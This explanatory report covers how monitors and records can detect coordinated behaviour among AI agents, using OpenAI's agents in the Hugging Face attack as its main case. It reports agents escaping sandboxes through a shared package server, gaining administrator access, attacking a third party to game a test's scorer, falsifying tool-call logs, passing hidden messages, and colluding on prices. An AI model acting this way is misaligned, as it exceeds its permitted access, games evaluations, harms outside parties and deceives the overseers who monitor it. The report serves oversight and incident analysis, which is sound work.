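# Detecting coordinated and emergent behaviour among AI agents across companies and platforms

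## What collective behaviour among AI agents is, and who can see it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out actions towards a goal. The model proposes a step, such as a search, a message or a purchase. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. Many agents now act at the same time for different people and companies, and they interact on websites and services that none of their makers control. Collective behaviour is a pattern across many agents that nobody can detect from any single agent's record. Examples are sellers' agents whose prices rise together, or agents that pool their answers to a test each should take alone.

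*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose agent negotiates with suppliers on an online marketplace, where each supplier has its own agent. Suppose the company is buying server hardware, and its agent runs on one AI company's model while the seller's agent runs on a competitor's. The two AI companies, which make and serve the models, are the providers. The buying company and the supplier, which put the agents to work, are the deployers. The marketplace, which belongs to a third company, is the platform. If the buyer sends twenty copies of its agent to twenty suppliers, each running copy is an instance, and thousands of other instances of the same model may be working for other deployers at the same time. Every run can leave a transcript, which holds the agent's messages, its tool calls and, if someone keeps it, its chain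 of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts.

In Reid and colleagues' example, the buyer cuts its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through the talks, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. An investigator could fully explain that failure from the buyer's own records. Suppose instead that all twenty suppliers' agents raise their prices by the same amount on the same morning. Each supplier's transcript may contain one sensible-looking price change, but no single transcript would show why all twenty agents made the same change at once.

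### Four patterns that look alike

The simplest explanation for the twenty price rises is a common cause, where the agents act alike because they share a model, a prompt or an event, without influencing one another. A jump in the cost of memory chips would explain the rises, and so might twenty suppliers running the same model on similar instructions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of the field for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that correlated decisions can come from a common cause or process as well as from communication, and they expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. Behaviour with a common cause can still do harm. Reid and colleagues imagine shoppers' agents that all switch to the same insurer after a small price cut. The insurer raises its price to cope with the rush, the agents all leave for the next-cheapest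 firm, and the cycle repeats. The first rush needs no influence between agents, but in the later ones the agents are responding to a price that their own switching has changed.

Alternatively, an error or an idea may have spread from agent to agent. For example, one supplier's agent might invent a shortage and put it in a listing, which other agents then read and repeat. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a similar case from a public experiment in its summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). An agent in a group with shared files referred to a contact list that did not exist, and a second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The rest took the file as evidence that a real list had recently been corrupted, and the whole group set about recovering it, although humans repeatedly told them that there had never been one.

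Hammond and colleagues measured a slower kind of decay by having GPT-3.5, an early model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. People can also start the spread deliberately. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to slip instructions to other agents through posts. An idea that spreads between agents, unlike one they share because of a common cause, has a first agent and a route by which each later agent could have picked it up, so an investigator with good enough records can try to trace it back.

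The suppliers' agents may instead have coordinated without exchanging a message. Each watches the others' prices, finds that rivals match every cut and follow most rises, and stops cutting. Such coordination is collusion when it gains the agents an advantage that their developers, deployers or rule-makers did not intend. Economists call it tacit collusion when the participants do not communicate. Tacit collusion predates language models. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28%, according to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite. (Reid and colleagues give roughly 36% for markets with two or three competitors.) Language models can do something similar in simulation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises an experiment in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms that each sold two goods. The firms divided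 the market without communicating, each withdrawing from the good that its rival could make more cheaply.

In explicit collusion, the agents exchange messages about what they are doing. This should be the easiest kind to catch, provided that whoever reads the messages recognises them as messages. Hammond and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, unnoticed by an equally capable overseer, 26% of the time. An observer who missed the hidden messages would mistake the collusion for tacit coordination. Hammond and colleagues therefore doubt that the traditional distinction between tacit and explicit collusion will hold for agents whose communication can look very different from ours.

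The right response depends on which explanation is correct. Suspending twenty sellers would be a mistake if a rise in chip prices explained their behaviour, and replacing a shared model would not stop agents that have learned to follow one another's prices. Statistical tests on activity records can separate some of these patterns, but real cases tend to mix them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) distinguishes misbehaviour that agents pass to one another from misbehaviour that a feature of their shared environment triggers in all of them at once. Instances of the same model working on the same task are exposed to both.

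### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. Hammond and colleagues argue that good results on such tests do not carry over to a group, for several independent reasons. Agents that faithfully serve people with clashing interests can end up in conflict. Their survey also cites theoretical work in which capable agents produce disastrous outcomes even though each acts on the values and preferences of the person it serves, however similar the agents' goals are. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound when other agents build on them. A group can also have abilities that no member has, because a harmful task may break down into steps that each look harmless.

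A group of agents can cause harm without any bad actor. Reid and colleagues describe a benchmark called GovSim, which includes a simulated fishery where groups of language models drew on a stock that would renew itself if they took little enough. Under neutral instructions, the models quickly exhausted the stock in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. They could have done so even if each individual catch was reasonable.

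Most research on AI collusion in early 2025 was, by Hammond and colleagues' own account, speculative or confined to simple settings. Anderson thinks events have since confirmed the warnings. His clearest example is an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude break the operation into innocent-looking subtasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Safeguards that judged each subtask separately let them through. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a large group of OpenAI's agents supports his argument less well, because those agents ran with weakened refusals and, Anderson suspects, were already looking for ways to cheat when they found one another.

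Some evidence points the other way. Anderson cites a result from Anthropic in which coordinated groups found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents that processed the same amount of text, and a 2026 study that found the spread of bad ideas between agents easy to prevent for now. Some researchers have argued that developers can rule out collusion by restricting agents' channels, training data and objectives, but Hammond and colleagues found very few tests of that claim. Restricting channels alone looks weak. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026), outside researchers documented agents that were supposed to only read the internet but found a way to post on a public wiki, where they shared answers. The evidence here doesn't show that groups are usually worse than their members, but somebody has to check the group as well as its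 members.

### One governing body, several, or none

Who can check depends on who governs the agents. In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. It can inspect, restrict or stop any of them, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from. A company's coding agents working on a private codebase are one example.

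Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. The server marketplace is an example if its terms bind every buyer and seller. Each company controls only its own agents, so trust depends on the common rules and on shared systems for identity, logging and dispute resolution.

No single body governs an *open environment*. An agent may be unable to determine whom its counterparty works for, or even whether the counterparty is an agent. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. They recommend that deployers either confine their own agents to narrow tasks or let them deal only with agents that have adopted the same voluntary standards.

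An organisation normally enters a tier by choosing to deploy agents there, whatever their abilities, but it can also end up in one by accident. Reid and colleagues use the term "substrate escape" for cases where someone induces an agent, during a run, to act on outside channels its deployer does not control. The wiki episode was a related accident in which agents governed by one company ended up talking on a website run by someone else, though they seem to have found the way there themselves.

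Beyond the first tier, a deployer faces what Reid and colleagues call the *population-scale monitoring gap*. Even if it can fully observe its own agents, it may be unable to see the wider pattern they are part of. In the marketplace, each supplier could read its own agent's entire transcript without learning that nineteen others had made the same move. Better monitoring of single agents does not close the gap, because the fault lies in the interactions. Under federated governance, the marketplace operator can watch for synchronised price moves or bids that reinforce one another, and the rules can require members to report incidents and share monitoring data. In open environments, no platform sits between all the participants, so by default no one has a view of all their interactions or responsibility for monitoring them. Reid and colleagues describe methods that would work from partial views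 as being at an early stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation seeks such methods in its call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*.

A supplier that could see the whole pattern might have little incentive to report it, because, as Reid and colleagues observe, collusion usually benefits the deployers whose agents collude and harms customers. A supplier with that view could also miss the pattern. OpenAI governed all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet at one point it cleared away the message board they were using without noticing what it was.

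### Five observers

The gap Reid and colleagues define concerns deployers. Other parties' views are limited in different ways. A provider can see across many deployers at once, but only where they use its models. The table shows what each party can ordinarily see, though contracts, privacy settings and retention periods often reduce this further.

| Observer | What it sees | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
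| Provider (the company behind the buyer's agent's model) | Inputs, outputs, tool requests and chain of thought for the instances it serves, across many deployers | Rival providers' agents, except for text its own agents receive; agents that run on downloaded copies of its model; most of what happens on the platform |
| Deployer (the buying company) | Its own agents' instructions, permissions, messages and actions, and their reasoning where the provider supplies it | Counterparties' instructions and reasoning; the pattern across other deployers |
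| Platform (the marketplace) | Every account's listings, bids, messages and timing on its own service | Why an agent acted; often which model it runs on or who controls it; contact between agents elsewhere |
| Network operator (a company that carries internet traffic) | Which addresses connect, when, and how much data passes, across many platforms | The content of encrypted traffic; the purpose of a connection; often whether a person or an agent made it |
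| Outside researcher | Public posts, edit histories and prices, sometimes on several platforms | Chain of thought, private messages and most deleted material; firm proof of whose agents they are |

In the wiki case, different parties could see different parts of the evidence. The site's moderators could see unwanted edits and delete them. The researchers behind collusion.wiki later collected about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history. They could read the agents' requests for answers but not their chain of thought, which only OpenAI held, and they could not establish whether the task was part of training or testing. They infer that OpenAI had found the message board because addresses linked to the company visited the wiki on 21 June 2026 and the agents' activity collapsed a day later.

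A platform with a complete list of its accounts can still misjudge how many independent parties are behind them. A thousand accounts that agree may belong to a thousand deployers with a common cause or to one person. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues could identify only around 17,000 people behind them.

### Whether rival providers' agents have coordinated

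In all the incidents that Anderson reviews, and in the wiki case, one provider's agents were spread over other organisations' platforms. None involved agents of rival providers coordinating with one another. OpenAI's agents used the wiki and attacked Hugging Face. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The GTG-1002 campaign ran on Claude alone, and human hackers set up the division of labour. Separately run agents do make contact when someone asks them to. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a long-running public experiment where agents assigned to reach agents elsewhere built a public repository as a meeting point.

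The lack of a known case of coordination between rival providers' agents is weak evidence that it does not happen, because a provider investigating its own agents is better placed to recognise its own model than anyone else's. Simulations give little reason to think that agents from different companies would be less able to coordinate. An experiment summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects* put agents running on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from three competing companies, into two-firm markets, with 90 runs under each set of rules. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs that shared a model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a difference in model size did not prevent price collusion either, as the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. Collusion broke down when the paired agents used different kinds of algorithm and could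 not read each other's signals. Agents from rival AI companies rarely differ in that way, since nearly all of them run on large language models.

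## How OpenAI's monitors missed 1,200 agents working together

OpenAI could see almost everything its agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It made the models, deployed the agents and ran the server where they met. It kept the server's logs and the agents' transcripts, including their chain of thought. But OpenAI did not begin to shut the group down until almost ten weeks after 12 May 2026, when an agent first left a message for others.

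The attacking agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared Artifactory, a package server for installing software, and the agents used it as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the group was a small minority of the runs a monitor would have had to search.

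Most of the discussion concerned tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. According to METR, the agents wanted a general way to fool the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. Some agents risked their own chances of passing by running experiments that others could learn from. Anyone reading one of those transcripts alone might see only a clumsy failure, because the requests that explained it were on the board.

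### The first notes, May 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, traces the board to training runs two months before the attack. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began to add their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the server.

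OpenAI reports no alert about the first note. The agent's transcript contained a plan to contact another agent, but on its own that was one stuck agent leaving a message that might never get an answer. To find a group, someone would have had to match the server's record of who wrote and read each file to the list of training runs. The shared credentials would have made this harder, since a login alone would not identify the run. An alert whenever an agent wrote a file of its own to the server would have been cruder, but it might have worked earlier. An agent first wrote such a file on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. OpenAI doesn't report how often agents left files there for harmless reasons, so it is hard to say how many false alarms that alert would have produced.

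By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Since a message board implies other writers, the team could have opened it, counted the authors and looked up their runs. It could also have checked whether the agents that reached the internet had first read the same messages.

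What the team did with its observation is unclear. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI staff saw agents communicating on several occasions, including this one, and decided neither to intervene nor to tell their superiors. OpenAI's account records the observation in late May but no decision about it. Mowshowitz's complaint that the report contains no employee's reasoning is better supported. Without that reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether the team misjudged what it saw or had nobody obvious to tell.

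On 11 June, while the board was in use, OpenAI began training the unusually persistent research model that later led the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The new model's agents could read what earlier models had left on the server. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply, which a monitor that counted only the total would have missed.

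### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to an agent or agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents in the evaluation were using the package server as an improvised message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The alert of 27 June looks like a failure to act, because the responders had already connected the two most important records, the network alert and the contents of the server. OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so a network scan during the test could have looked like an agent doing its job. But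 the test's rules required each agent to attack its own target, alone and offline, so a network scan could not have been part of that job.

The responders could also have compared their findings with what the internal team had seen a month earlier. Together, the two observations would have shown that the board had lasted longer than individual runs and had spread from training into evaluation. A fuller look at the server might also have changed the advice, because agents had gained administrator access to it the day before. OpenAI reports finding evidence of this access only on 5 July.

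### The outage and rebuild, 4 to 6 July

Late on 4 July, heavy agent activity made the package server unavailable. A monitoring alert the next day brought in incident responders, who found an unauthorised user account and other changes that only an administrator could have made. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. (The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, lists the rebuild under 8 July.)

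OpenAI treated this as a compromised server, and the repair was sensible for that problem. OpenAI closed the known route to administrator access and reported the flaw to the software's maker. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board. The leaders of detection and response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although colleagues had identified it eight days earlier.

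Responders could have discovered that the agents were acting as a group in three ways. They could have compared the files on the outage with those on the 27 June alert, which concerned the same server and the same kind of evaluation. They could have broken down the traffic by run to see whether one faulty agent or many had overloaded the server. They could also have checked the old server's storage, which they had preserved and which presumably still held the agents' messages.

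The repair held for less than two days. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board that worked differently. METR found that within a few hours of the first message on what became the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. They later assigned work to one another and agreed on signals such as HOLD and VETO. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

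### What Hugging Face saw

OpenAI reports no alert of its own during the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security signals, and it found the intrusion by correlating several of them. It then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own machines.

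Hugging Face followed this on 27 July with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The log contains roughly 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face grouped into 6,280 clusters, and most of the activity took place on a single day. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 to 13 July, so the longer window probably includes earlier preparation. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The 16 July disclosure came before either company knew they were dealing with the same incident, so it is better evidence of what Hugging Face could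 work out alone.

Hugging Face could work out much of what had happened. On 16 July it described an autonomous agent system acting through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. It didn't know which model was involved, and suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. It also couldn't easily have told whether this was a single program with many workers or hundreds of separately launched agents recruiting one another, because most of the recruiting took place on OpenAI's server. Hugging Face would have had to compare its log with the message board, which it had no way of knowing existed.

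OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, though Willison lists the contact under 16 July. As a customer, it wanted to know whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's agents had already posted Hugging Face credentials on the message board on 10 and 11 July. A search of the package server for Hugging Face's name would very probably have found them, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing one.

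### How two investigations became one

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server. Responders linthe activity to ExploitGym and began to stop the test at 17:37, five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alert. In a separate run that day, agents on a different internal model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left on the server. The two groups didn't need to run at the same time, so an investigator who looked only for live conversations would have missed the connection. A record of who created each file and who later read it could have revealed it.

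In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They did not yet know that they were dealing with the Hugging Face attack. They found the link through an account that agents had used to store material at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files that responders preserved from the account included Hugging Face credentials.

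When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face then reported that the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account had also appeared in its investigation.

The credentials were probably the weakest of these indicators. OpenAI's agents had found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, and an unrelated intruder could have found some of the same ones. OpenAI concluded from the match only that there might have been a single incident. The hostname was far more specific because it identified a machine that OpenAI ran. The shared account placed both sets of evidence in one storage location. All three would be very hard to explain by chance.

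The discovery was still partly luck. OpenAI called to get credentials replaced, not to check whether the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had presumably held the hostname since the attack, but four days earlier it could not name the model or its operator. OpenAI could recognise its own server immediately but did not have Hugging Face's logs.

OpenAI said in its statement of 21 July 2026 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the statement did not mention the observation in late May or the alert of 27 June, which the public learned about later. In August, OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post published the same day used "should" instead of "could".

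### Would chain-of-thought monitoring have caught it?

Before the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that check an agent's reasoning and actions for misconduct. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its large training runs, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

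Many of the agents described what they were doing in terms that a monitor could hardly miss. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." METR quotes another expressing delight at finding a shared message board and other agents on it. OpenAI also ran a separate reviewing model on a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

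But a retrospective test like this is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident. OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to find these particular behaviours after studying them, and it doesn't make clear whether the system behind the "more than a day" claim includes those improvements. If it does, the monitors were tested on behaviours they had already been improved to detect. OpenAI also gives no figure for precision, the share of alarms that turn out to be real. A monitor that flagged a tenth of all hacking runs would have caught this group too, but staff might soon have learned to ignore it. METR's investigation can't resolve these questions, because its remit did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the claims in OpenAI's report.

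The records a monitor would read may also be unreliable. METR found signs that agents had falsified the record of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, mostly in small tests. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, so falsified records would probably have misled a monitor that reads the chain of thought less than one that relies on tool calls.

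The claim covers only the July attack, not the May and June training runs in which the board first appeared. OpenAI does not disclose whether its monitors covered those runs, or whether the internal team's observation in late May came from one of them. A warning just over a day before the breach would have come early on 10 July, when the new board had already been running for about a day and a half. An earlier page would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the staff on call on 27 June did not act on theirs.

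### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For Astra-class models, the next generation at the time, it also requires this monitoring for all other work with tools. OpenAI is also setting a common minimum for network and account monitoring across its research systems, and is adding sensors on individual machines, along with decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

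When a monitor flags something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The paged staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. So even if everyone meets these targets, a serious case could run for about an hour after detection.

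Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they let it continue because they saw no need to stop it. Had OpenAI applied the same limit to the alert on 19 July, it would have paused the agents by about 12:33, two hours before they read the stored secrets. The rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June. The scan was real, but staff who believed that scanning was part of a hacking test might have called the alert a false positive and let the run continue. The rule is also written for chain-of-thought monitors, while the alerts in June and July came from security tools.

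Other parts of the plan deal with that ambiguity. OpenAI is developing a list of behaviours, graded by severity, that staff must escalate. It includes unauthorised coordination across agents or runs. Under such a list, the message board alone would have been grounds for escalation on 27 June, whatever staff thought of the scan. The plan also specifies which teams must take part in a response and who may pause or restart a run. OpenAI is building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and others to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page. In August, it said both were unfinished.

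Whether staff will use these powers depends partly on how a pause would affect them. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces part of a *New York Times* investigation by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman. Months before the attack, two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time.

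## Which records a monitor needs, and who holds them

OpenAI already held the records that would have exposed its agents' message board. An investigator looking into the twenty price rises on the server marketplace would start with much less, perhaps only the marketplace's list of prices and times. Up to twenty suppliers and several AI companies hold the other records that could explain the rises.

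In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed three measures: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring of its activity, and logs of its inputs and outputs. A monitor could combine such data from several agents, for example to check whether prices move together.

### What each record adds

The most basic record is the tool call, a request an agent sends to other software, such as an instruction to change a listed price. The provider can see every tool call its model requests, while the marketplace sees only those that reach its own service. With timestamps, tool calls can show that twenty agents acted within the same minute, or that one moved first and the rest followed. The order becomes less certain when an investigator combines logs from several companies. If one supplier's clock runs thirty seconds fast, its agent may appear to follow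 a price change that it led. Timestamps reveal little on their own, but a full list of tool calls can reveal a supplier's pricing strategy.

Messages between agents are more direct evidence of influence. A platform holds the messages that pass through it, and the deployers and providers at each end may hold copies. Messages may contain confidential offers, so a monitor might first ask only for the sender, recipient and time of each one. Those details would show which agents were in contact, but not whether they were discussing prices or asking about a delivery. Even those details can expose business relationships that the firms would rather keep private.

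Agents can also influence one another through the files, notes and databases they use as memory. Logs of memory reads and writes can connect agents that never ran at the same time, such as the OpenAI agents that used material left by earlier ones. The deployer or the company that hosts the storage usually has these logs, and the stored files may include a user's personal documents. Chan and colleagues recommend keeping some logs well beyond an agent's lifetime, and combining the logs of two agents when one effectively continues the other.

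An agent's chain of thought might show why it acted, which none of these other records can. If an agent wrote, before raising its price, that the others would follow if it went first, that would be better evidence of a plan than a price chart. The provider holds the full reasoning, and deployers may get only a summary or nothing. Reasoning text can repeat confidential material the agent has read. Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold it, because rivals could train their own models on it.

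Account and network data help investigators work out which accounts belong together. Platforms hold account names, login records and internet addresses, and network operators can see which addresses connect to each other. Two supposedly unrelated suppliers that log in with the same credential are probably connected. A shared address is weaker evidence, since thousands of unrelated agents may run in one cloud company's data centre. For agents that run on people's own devices, the same data can reveal where those people are and which sites they use.

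The model version can help identify a common cause. If all twenty agents received the same model update the night before the price rises, the update is an obvious candidate. The provider knows the exact version, the deployer often knows only the product's name, and the marketplace may know neither. A supplier may not want competitors to learn which model it uses, and will probably be even more protective of its instructions to the agent. Version numbers are also unreliable for tracking an agent over time. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) warns that a developer can easily copy or slightly modify a sanctioned model and present it as a new one.

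Finally, the investigator may need to know an agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for. Whoever opened the account or took the payment may have this information, though perhaps only as an unverified name. It could show that one business controls several apparently competing suppliers. It is also the most privacy-sensitive information, because it connects everything the agent did to a person or company.

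Some of these records may no longer exist when an investigator asks for them. Chan and colleagues point out that a provider can monitor activity in real time without storing it, which suits customers who want confidentiality. Real-time monitoring works for clear violations, such as an agent using a forbidden tool, but less well for groups, because an action may look suspicious only after other agents respond. When they wrote, Google's no-logging terms still allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours, which would be too short to connect agents that left each other notes a week apart.

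### The least data for each question

A monitor seldom needs every record at once. The table gives the least data that could plausibly answer each question about a group.

| Question | Least data | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts acted together? | Time and type of each account's actions, during the event and in an ordinary period | Platform |
| Did they share a cause? | The same data, plus model versions, a way to compare instructions, and the times of outside events | Providers and deployers, as well as the platform |
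| Who influenced whom? | Who wrote and who read each message, file or price, in a reliable order | The platform where they met, or the deployers and providers |
| Did they intend it? | Reasoning or messages from before the act, plus the tool calls that followed | Providers, sometimes deployers |
| How many independent parties took part? | A code for each account that is the same whenever the principal is the same | Whoever verified the principals' identities |

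These data make an answer possible but do not guarantee one. If one supplier's agent read another's message and then raised its price, the message could have influenced that decision. To show that it did, an investigator would need evidence of what the agent would have done without the message, for example from similar agents that never saw it.

Access can also grow in stages. Chan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of data: summary statistics, records without names, and records that identify users. They also distinguish three ways to share it: handing over a whole archive, answering approved searches, and releasing particular records for a compelling reason. The marketplace could begin by publishing how closely suppliers' prices move together. An investigator who found something odd could ask for the price history of each unnamed account, and an independent adjudicator could later approve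 the release of names.

An investigator who starts with a small set of records may miss important evidence. According to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), METR's team investigating the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments from the message board. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Even so, MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. An investigator who accepts a minimal set of records should have the right to obtain more later.

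### What an agent identifier contains

Records are much easier to combine if they identify the same agent in the same way. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance, which for a chatbot would be roughly a single chat session. Existing labels are too broad or too local. A user account covers all the agents one person runs, and an access token for a hotel-booking service cannot identify the same agent on a flight-booking site.

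Their ID has two parts. The first is an identifier, a string of characters unique to that instance. The second is a set of attributes, which might include the deployer's name, safety test results, past incidents and links to related agents. The links could help when an agent creates others. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to run an influence campaign, and it starts a separate agent for each person it targets. If each new agent's ID links to the original, an investigator who finds one of them can find the campaign.

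Some attributes can be useful even when many agents share them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls these partial identifiers. If each agent disclosed the name of its model, the marketplace could check whether all twenty used the same one, though it could not tell from the name which agent had raised a price. An agent could disclose its model's name without revealing whom it works for.

An ID is only useful if the recipient can trust it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks: someone alters a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, forges an ID in another organisation's name, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures help with all three. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests under a standard called RFC 9421, which works roughly as follows:

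1. OpenAI creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. Before the agent's request goes out, software uses the private key to sign chosen parts of it, such as the website's address and the time.
3. The website obtains the public key and checks the signature against the request it received.
4. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed part or used a different private key. The site can also reject signatures that are too old, which makes it harder to reuse a copied request.

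A successful signature check shows that the request came from a holder of OpenAI's private key, which should be ChatGPT Agent. It does not show which instance sent the request, or on whose behalf, unless the signed parts include that information.

### Exposing false crowds

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many false identities to gain influence over a system. Suppose a single firm controls fifteen of the twenty supplier accounts on the marketplace. Giving each agent its own verified ID would make matters worse, because the marketplace might then mistake the firm's fifteen agents for fifteen independent businesses. To detect the attack, the marketplace needs IDs that link all fifteen agents to the same principal.

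*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) calls this identity binding. Someone first verifies the identity of a person or company, then links that identity to an agent or its actions. The paper compares this to car registration, where a registry links a number plate to a driver. It also describes a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from multiple fake accounts. A platform that could connect such accounts to one person would be much more likely to notice the fraud.

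*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes one way to link agents to the users who created them. When a user creates an agent, the system adds the agent's identifier to a list attached to that user's account. The proposal stores this list on a blockchain, but a provider's customer database could also hold it if outsiders trusted the provider.

The marketplace doesn't have to learn the principal's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold identities and reveal them only when necessary, as internet service providers can identify customers in a criminal investigation. The intermediary might give the marketplace a random code for each principal, so the fifteen accounts would all show the same code.

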